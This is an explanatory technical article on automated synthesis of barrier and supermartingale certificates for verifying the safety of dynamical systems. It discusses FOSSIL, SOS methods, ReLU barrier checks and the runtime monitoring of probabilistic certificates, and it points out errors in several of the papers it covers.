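For a second comparison, Peruffo and colleagues used the SOSTOOLS package to search for polynomial certificates of degree up to 4. It produced candidates for five of the eight models in 8 to 26 seconds each. Z3 proved the candidate for the hybrid model, refuted the one for the polynomial model and timed out on the other three, which had four, six and eight variables. SOSTOOLS found no candidate for Darboux, exponential or obstacle, and the last two are not polynomial models.

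On the hybrid model SOSTOOLS was the faster method. Finding and proving its candidate took 12.4 seconds, compared with 24.5 for the neural loop.

Peruffo and colleagues blame the timeouts on badly scaled candidates, whose coefficients differ greatly in size and have many decimal places. The tasks were also unequal, because on the three large models the network could express only linear functions. A linear function of eight variables has nine coefficients, while a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 495. A fairer test would have limited SOSTOOLS to degree 1 as well.

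They also object that SOS methods are unsound, but exact arithmetic can repair that. The Darboux line is a small example. Minus its Lie derivative on the boundary equals

0.92x² − 0.16x + 0.05 = 0.92(x − 2/23)² + 99/2300

Anyone can check this identity in fractions, and its right-hand side is clearly positive.

In *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Safety Verification of Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Panja and Platzer (2025) automate this kind of proof. Their method uses a theorem, the Real Nullstellensatz. If a set of polynomial equations has no common real solution, the theorem guarantees that some combination of them has the form 1 + (a sum of squares) = 0. No real numbers can satisfy that equation, so finding such a combination proves that the original set has no real solution.

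The method encodes a violation of the certificate conditions as polynomial equations. A single sum-of-squares (SOS) program then searches for both the certificate and a combination of those equations that yields a contradiction. Finally, the method rounds the entries of Q, the matrix that describes the squares, to fractions and checks that Q still has no negative eigenvalues.

Panja and Platzer presented this at a control conference in December 2025, with four examples. Their method needs no separate check that may time out, as Z3 did on the large models. But it requires dB/dt ≤ λB throughout the domain with a constant λ, so it could not find the Darboux line. They also work out the combination in detail only for the initial set, and a complete proof needs exact identities for the other two conditions as well.

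### Four, six and eight variables

Peruffo and colleagues included the three large models to show that the method extends to higher dimensions. The largest comes from a single equation for a quantity x and its first eight derivatives, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k-th derivative:

x⁽⁸⁾ + 20x⁽⁷⁾ + 170x⁽⁶⁾ + 800x⁽⁵⁾ + 2273x⁽⁴⁾ + 3980x⁽³⁾ + 4180x⁽²⁾ + 2400x⁽¹⁾ + 576 = 0

The eight state variables are x and its first seven derivatives. Apart from the constant 576, the dynamics are linear. The constant is probably a misprint for 576x, because the coefficients match those of the polynomial (s + 1)²(s + 2)²(s + 3)²(s + 4)². *PRoTECT* (2024), a paper on a later tool for constructing barrier certificates, gives the same system with 576x.

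The network for these models has two neurons of order one, so B is a linear function plus a constant, and the boundary B = 0 is a flat plane. The Lie derivative of B is also linear. The slowest of the three queries therefore reduces to checking whether a linear function is positive anywhere on a flat slice of a ball, which a short formula can do.

With 576x as the last term, one can write down a certificate without a search. For example, the smaller equation x⁽²⁾ + 3x⁽¹⁾ + 2x = 0 has the polynomial s² + 3s + 2 = (s + 1)(s + 2). The factor s + 2 gives the combination z = x⁽¹⁾ + 2x, and the equation implies that dz/dt = −z. Similarly, dividing the eighth-degree polynomial by s + 1 gives a combination z of the eight state variables with dz/dt = −z, and all its coefficients are positive.

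In the initial set, a small ball around (1, …, 1), every variable is positive, so z is positive. In the unsafe set, a small ball around (−2, …, −2), every variable is at most −1.6. The coefficients of z add up to 7,200, so z is at most −11,520 in the unsafe set. The function B = −z − 1 is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. Where B = 0, z = −1, so z rises at rate 1 and B falls at rate 1.

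The preprint also places the unsafe set entirely outside the domain in six and eight variables. Its text gives the domain a radius of 4, while the unsafe ball has a radius of at most 0.4 and a centre about 4.9 from the origin in six variables and 5.7 in eight. (The printed formula gives the domain a radius of only 2, which widens the gap.) With these sets, a trajectory that stays in the domain could never reach the unsafe set, so no certificate would be necessary. The learner still had to separate the initial and unsafe balls, because the queries for those sets do not depend on the domain. *PRoTECT* replaces the balls with boxes.

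These tests measure how the solver's running time grows with the number of variables. In the repeats, an average Z3 call took 0.67 seconds with six variables and 32 seconds with eight, and the slowest call took 52 of the 60 seconds allowed. These problems had flat certificates and almost linear dynamics, the easiest kind for the solver.

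## FOSSIL and the work that followed, 2021 to 2026

Giacobbe's first paper on barrier-certificate synthesis in this line of work was FOSSIL, which Abate and colleagues presented at the HSCC conference in May 2021. FOSSIL implements the counterexample-guided loop as software that other people can run. The user supplies the differential equation, the sets and the shape of the network. For barriers, the tool uses the strict third condition, which avoids the flaw in the TACAS preprint.

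### Four components

Two other components of FOSSIL pass information between the learner and the verifier. The translator converts the trained network into a formula that the solver can read. The consolidator turns each counterexample into a batch of training states, using the random sampling and gradient steps of the TACAS method.

The translator also rounds the formula's coefficients. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis*, explain that training often leaves coefficients around 10⁻⁸, which slow the solver down. Rounding happens before verification, so the proof covers the rounded formula and not the network as trained. Suppose the initial set extends up to x = 1.004 and training produces B = x − 1.004. This is zero at the edge of the set, so it meets the first condition. Rounded to two decimals,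 it becomes B = x − 1, which equals 0.004 at the same state and fails. The verifier finds the failure and returns the state to the learner. If the tool rounded after verification, the user would get x − 1 with a proof about x − 1.004.

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Certificates*, a poster by Edwards, Abate and colleagues, demonstrates FOSSIL on a polynomial model in two variables with non-convex initial and unsafe sets. The network had two hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons, and 501 weights and biases in total. FOSSIL found and proved a certificate in two rounds, which took 60 seconds. Sigmoids contain exponentials, so the proof must have come from dReal, not Z3.

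### Fossil 2.0

Later tests of the first release on sigmoid networks gave less favorable results than the poster. In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) ran the old and new versions ten times each on two barrier benchmarks. With five sigmoid neurons, the first release succeeded once, in 100 seconds, while the new version succeeded every time and took 7 seconds on average. With two layers of ten neurons, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% and the average time fell from 102 seconds to 29. They attribute the improvement to a better loss function, better communication between the components and leaner code. Giacobbe is not an author of Fossil 2.0, but they thank him and Ahmed for contributing to the original release.

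Fossil 2.0 also accepts models that move in discrete steps, adds a third solver, CVC5, and raises the number of properties it can prove from two to seven. One of the new properties is "reach while avoid", which means that every trajectory gets to a goal set in finite time and stays inside a safe set until then. Its certificate V must satisfy three conditions, where γ is a positive number:

- V ≤ 0 on the initial set.
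- V > 0 on the edge of the safe set.
- V falls at a rate of at least γ at every safe state where V ≤ 0, except in the goal set.

A trajectory starts with V at or below zero and can't leave the safe set before reaching the goal, because V would have to rise above zero first. It also can't stay in the safe set forever without reaching the goal, because V has a minimum there and so can't keep falling at rate γ.

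The circle from the spiral example also meets these conditions, with V = x² + y² − 4, a safe disc of radius 2.4 and a goal disc of radius 1, both centered at the origin. Outside the goal, V falls at a rate of at least 2. It starts at −1.75 or lower and equals −3 at the edge of the goal, so every trajectory reaches the goal within 0.625 time units.

The new version can also design a controller. A second network computes the control input from the state, and the learner trains it alongside the certificate. Training can lower the Lie derivative by changing either the certificate's gradient or the velocity. Edwards and colleagues found that this did not reliably produce good controllers when the model must reach a goal. They added a loss term that depends only on the angle between the state and the velocity, and is lowest when the model heads straight for the origin. In their case study, a pendulum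 with two control inputs, the tool took 50 seconds to find a controller and the two functions that prove it correct. One of the inputs changes the angle directly, which makes this pendulum easier to control than a real one.

In a later journal article, also called *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2026) acknowledge that the computation needed for SMT solving limits the tool's scale. The highest dimension in their results is eight. The size of the candidate networks also limits the tool, which handles only deterministic models. In the 2023 paper, the tool took an average of 124 seconds on the eight-variable safety benchmark, spent about three quarters of that time on verification, and succeeded in 70% of runs. The network's ten neurons all had order one, so the certificate was a plane, as in the TACAS experiments.

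### Cheaper checks for ReLU barriers

Other groups have tried to reduce the computation needed for verification by exploiting the structure of the network. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, work with ordinary ReLU networks, whose kinks had led Zhao and colleagues to design a smooth replacement. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is a linear function, w · x + b, within each one. Its Lie derivative there is w · f(x), so no derivative is needed at a kink.

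Ren and colleagues prove that trajectories can't leave the safe side exactly when, in every region that the boundary passes through, the motion on the boundary points inwards or along it. This condition is a weak inequality, but the cubic counterexample to the TACAS condition does not apply to it, because a linear function that crosses zero has a non-zero gradient and they assume that f is smooth enough for only one trajectory to pass through each state.

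Their algorithm picks a state in the initial set and one in the unsafe set, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds the boundary. From there it steps from region to neighbouring region, which reaches the whole boundary if the boundary is connected. An earlier method, by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, also had to examine every combination of regions that meet. Ten regions that share a point give 1,023 combinations, whereas the new method examines at most the ten regions. The table shows some running times in seconds.

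| Model | Hidden neurons | Ren and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3, 2 variables | 32 | 3.89 | 24.10 |
| Arch3, 2 variables | 128 | 204.78 | 198.17 |
| Complex, 3 variables | 32, 32 | 79.57 | 1,132.23 |
| Complex, 3 variables | 96, 96 | 19,686.48 | out of memory |
| Decay, 6 variables | 8, 8 | 347.72 | 4,381.28 |
| Decay, 6 variables | 12, 12 | 31,112.56 | out of memory |

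The new method can prove or disprove a barrier, and it gave a result for every network. The older method proved five of the seven Arch3 barriers and none of the others. But the new method took more than eight and a half hours to check one finished 24-neuron network on the six-variable model, 89 times as long as with 16 neurons. A synthesis loop would have to repeat that check in every round.

### From certainty to probability

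Abate (2025) calls this combination of learning and checking "neural proofs" in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. Giacobbe's later papers extend the approach to systems that behave partly at random.

Random noise breaks the idea of a barrier that no trajectory crosses. If gusts of any strength can hit an aircraft, there is always some chance that a series of them will push it into the unsafe set. The useful question is how large that chance is. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, train networks that prove an upper limit on it. Their model is a stochastic differential equation:

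dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW

The first term is the usual motion. In the second, W is a Wiener process, which is continuous random jitter, and g sets its strength. Because the path of V(X) is now random, the certificate conditions use the expected rate of change of V in place of the Lie derivative. For one variable this is

GV = f V′ + ½ g² V″

The first term is the Lie derivative. The second appears because noise can raise the average of V even when it pushes equally in both directions. For example, if V = x² and x = 1, a push of 0.1 either way gives 1.21 or 0.81, which average 1.01. Noise can also stabilize a system. In an example from the paper, dX = 0.4X dt + σX dW, the state grows without limit when σ = 0 but settles at zero when σ is above about 0.894.

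To prove that a model reaches a target while avoiding the unsafe set, V must be nonnegative, at most α on the initial set, and at least β on the unsafe set, where α is smaller than β. Until the model reaches the target, GV must also stay below zero by some margin wherever V is at most β. V is then a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected future value never exceeds its present value.

The probability of reaching the unsafe set first is then at most α/β. To see why, stop each trajectory when it reaches either the target or the level β, and let p be the probability that it reaches β. V is at least β in those cases and at least zero in the others, so its final average is at least pβ. The average started at α or less and has not risen, so pβ ≤ α.

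For example, take dX = −X dt + 0.5X dW, with initial states between −1 and 1, a target between −0.5 and 0.5, and unsafe states where |x| ≥ 3. With V = x², GV = −2x² + 0.25x² = −1.75x². V is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 9 on the unsafe states, so the model reaches the target safely with probability at least 8/9. With V = x⁴, GV = −2.5x⁴ and the bound improves to 80/81. The best power is |x|⁹, for which GV = 0. It limits the probability of ever reaching the unsafe states to 1 in 19,683. A valid certificate can therefore give a very pessimistic bound, so training has to look for a certificate that gives a tighter one.

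### Training and checking V

The learner fixes the levels α and β in advance from the probability the user requires. With α = 1 and a required probability of 90%, β must be at least 10, and Neustroev and colleagues set it somewhat higher to leave room for error in the check. The loss sums the violations at random sample points and penalises large weights, which make the network harder to verify.

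The verifier divides the state space into boxes and, instead of an SMT solver, uses interval bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network and returns guaranteed limits on the output. The limits may be loose. If the box in the example above runs from 1 to 3, the term −2x² is at most −2 and 0.25x² is at most 2.25, so adding the limits gives GV ≤ 0.25, although the true maximum is −1.75. The verifier then splits the box. The limit is −1 from 1 to 2 and −5.75 from 2 to 3, so both halves pass. A box in n dimensions splits into 2ⁿ smaller ones, so this method also needs much more computation as dimensions are added.

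As printed, the rule for choosing boxes skips any box in which V crosses β or the lower level where checking stops, so a state in such a box could violate the condition unnoticed. Checking those boxes too would fix this.

Neustroev and colleagues tested the method on two models with two variables each, using five random seeds per model, and obtained certificates for both. The first model is a pendulum controlled by a neural network. Training it needed 3.2 checks on average, and each check took an average of 14.9 seconds. The second is a two-variable version of geometric Brownian motion, a process common in finance. Training for this model needed an average of 11.2 checks, at 21.1 seconds each. They did not compare the method with others because they knew of none that did the same job.

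The printed equation for the second model has a sign error. It subtracts the control input, and the controller is −x, so the control pushes the state away from zero and the model is unstable. With the sign corrected, V = x² + y² has GV = −2.96(x² + y²), so a simple quadratic is a certificate, and this model is an easier test than the pendulum.

### Staying in the target

The same paper claims a bound on the probability that the model stays in the target forever. The bound uses two lower levels of V, α_S and β_S, and every state where V ≤ β_S must be inside the target. GV must be negative until V has fallen to α_S. According to the theorem, the model then stays in the target with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S.

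The printed conditions do not guarantee this. They place no limit on GV where V is below α_S, so V may rise there and return to α_S repeatedly. Each return carries a new risk, of up to α_S/β_S, that V reaches β_S and the trajectory perhaps leaves the target. Over unlimited time these risks can add up to certainty.

The pendulum shows the problem, because its noise has constant strength even at the upright position, where Neustroev and colleagues assume in their theory that noise vanishes. Every second, the noise has at least a fixed positive chance of pushing the pendulum out of the target. The pendulum will therefore eventually leave with probability 1, and no certificate can prove that it has a positive chance of staying forever.

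One repair is to require that GV is never positive below α_S either. The function x² in the earlier example meets this requirement. The repair does not affect the bound on reaching the target safely, because that bound does not depend on these lower levels.

### Logic, hardware and deployed systems

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends probability bounds to specifications in temporal logic, such as "visit this region infinitely often". The method combines a set that the system probably never leaves with a proof that any trajectory staying in the set meets the specification. In one example, a gambler starts with 10 coins and wins each one-coin bet with probability 0.51. The true probability of going broke is about 0.67, and a certificate that covers fortunes below 50 coins proves that it is at least 0.62. The paper's software searches for polynomial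 certificates rather than neural ones.

Neural networks are used again in work on reactive systems, such as digital circuits, which keep responding to inputs. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, which Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2025, extends an earlier neural method from liveness (something good eventually happens) to safety. The networks represent inductive invariants, the step-by-step counterparts of barrier certificates. An inductive invariant contains every initial state and excludes every unsafe one, and no step leads out of it.

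Two papers from 2026 address where certificates come from and whether they still hold after deployment. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Contro and colleagues, including Giacobbe, starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding it. A value function gives the total reward the policy can expect from each state, giving later rewards less weight. If the reward comes from reaching a goal, the value tends to rise as the system approaches it, so a constant minus the value tends to fall. The paper proves that, with a suitable reward and a policy that meets the specification with probability 1, this difference is a supermartingale certificate. The theorems cover continuous state spaces, but the experiments used a finite grid.

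A certificate proves a property of a model, but the real system may behave differently. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a monitor that observes the deployed system and places imaginary bets against the certificate. In their example, a robot moves towards a target in small steps, and in the model each step slips backwards with probability 1/4. A slip scores +3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the average score under the model is zero.

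Suppose the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and always stakes half of it. A slip then multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. As long as the model is right, the expected wealth stays at 1. By the α/β argument, a monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. On a slope steep enough to make the robot slip every time, ten steps would set off the alarm. There is no similar limit on the chance of missing a violation, and Giacobbe and colleagues study missed violations by experiment.

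### Projects and stated aims

The University of Birmingham lists four projects on which Giacobbe has had funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. He leads "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", which runs from September 2025 to February 2027, and led "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", which was due to end in September 2026. He was also co-investigator on "Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification", also due to end in September 2026, and on a project with AstraZeneca in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which was due to end in April 2026.

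In a 2025 paper in the AI alignment track of the AAAI conference, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina write that verifiable guarantees are "essential for building trust between a system, its users, and the regulators". They argue that autonomous systems with neural networks are often too opaque for engineers to construct proofs by hand, so the construction has to be automatic. They plan to train controllers together with their certificates and to cover a wider range of temporal logic.
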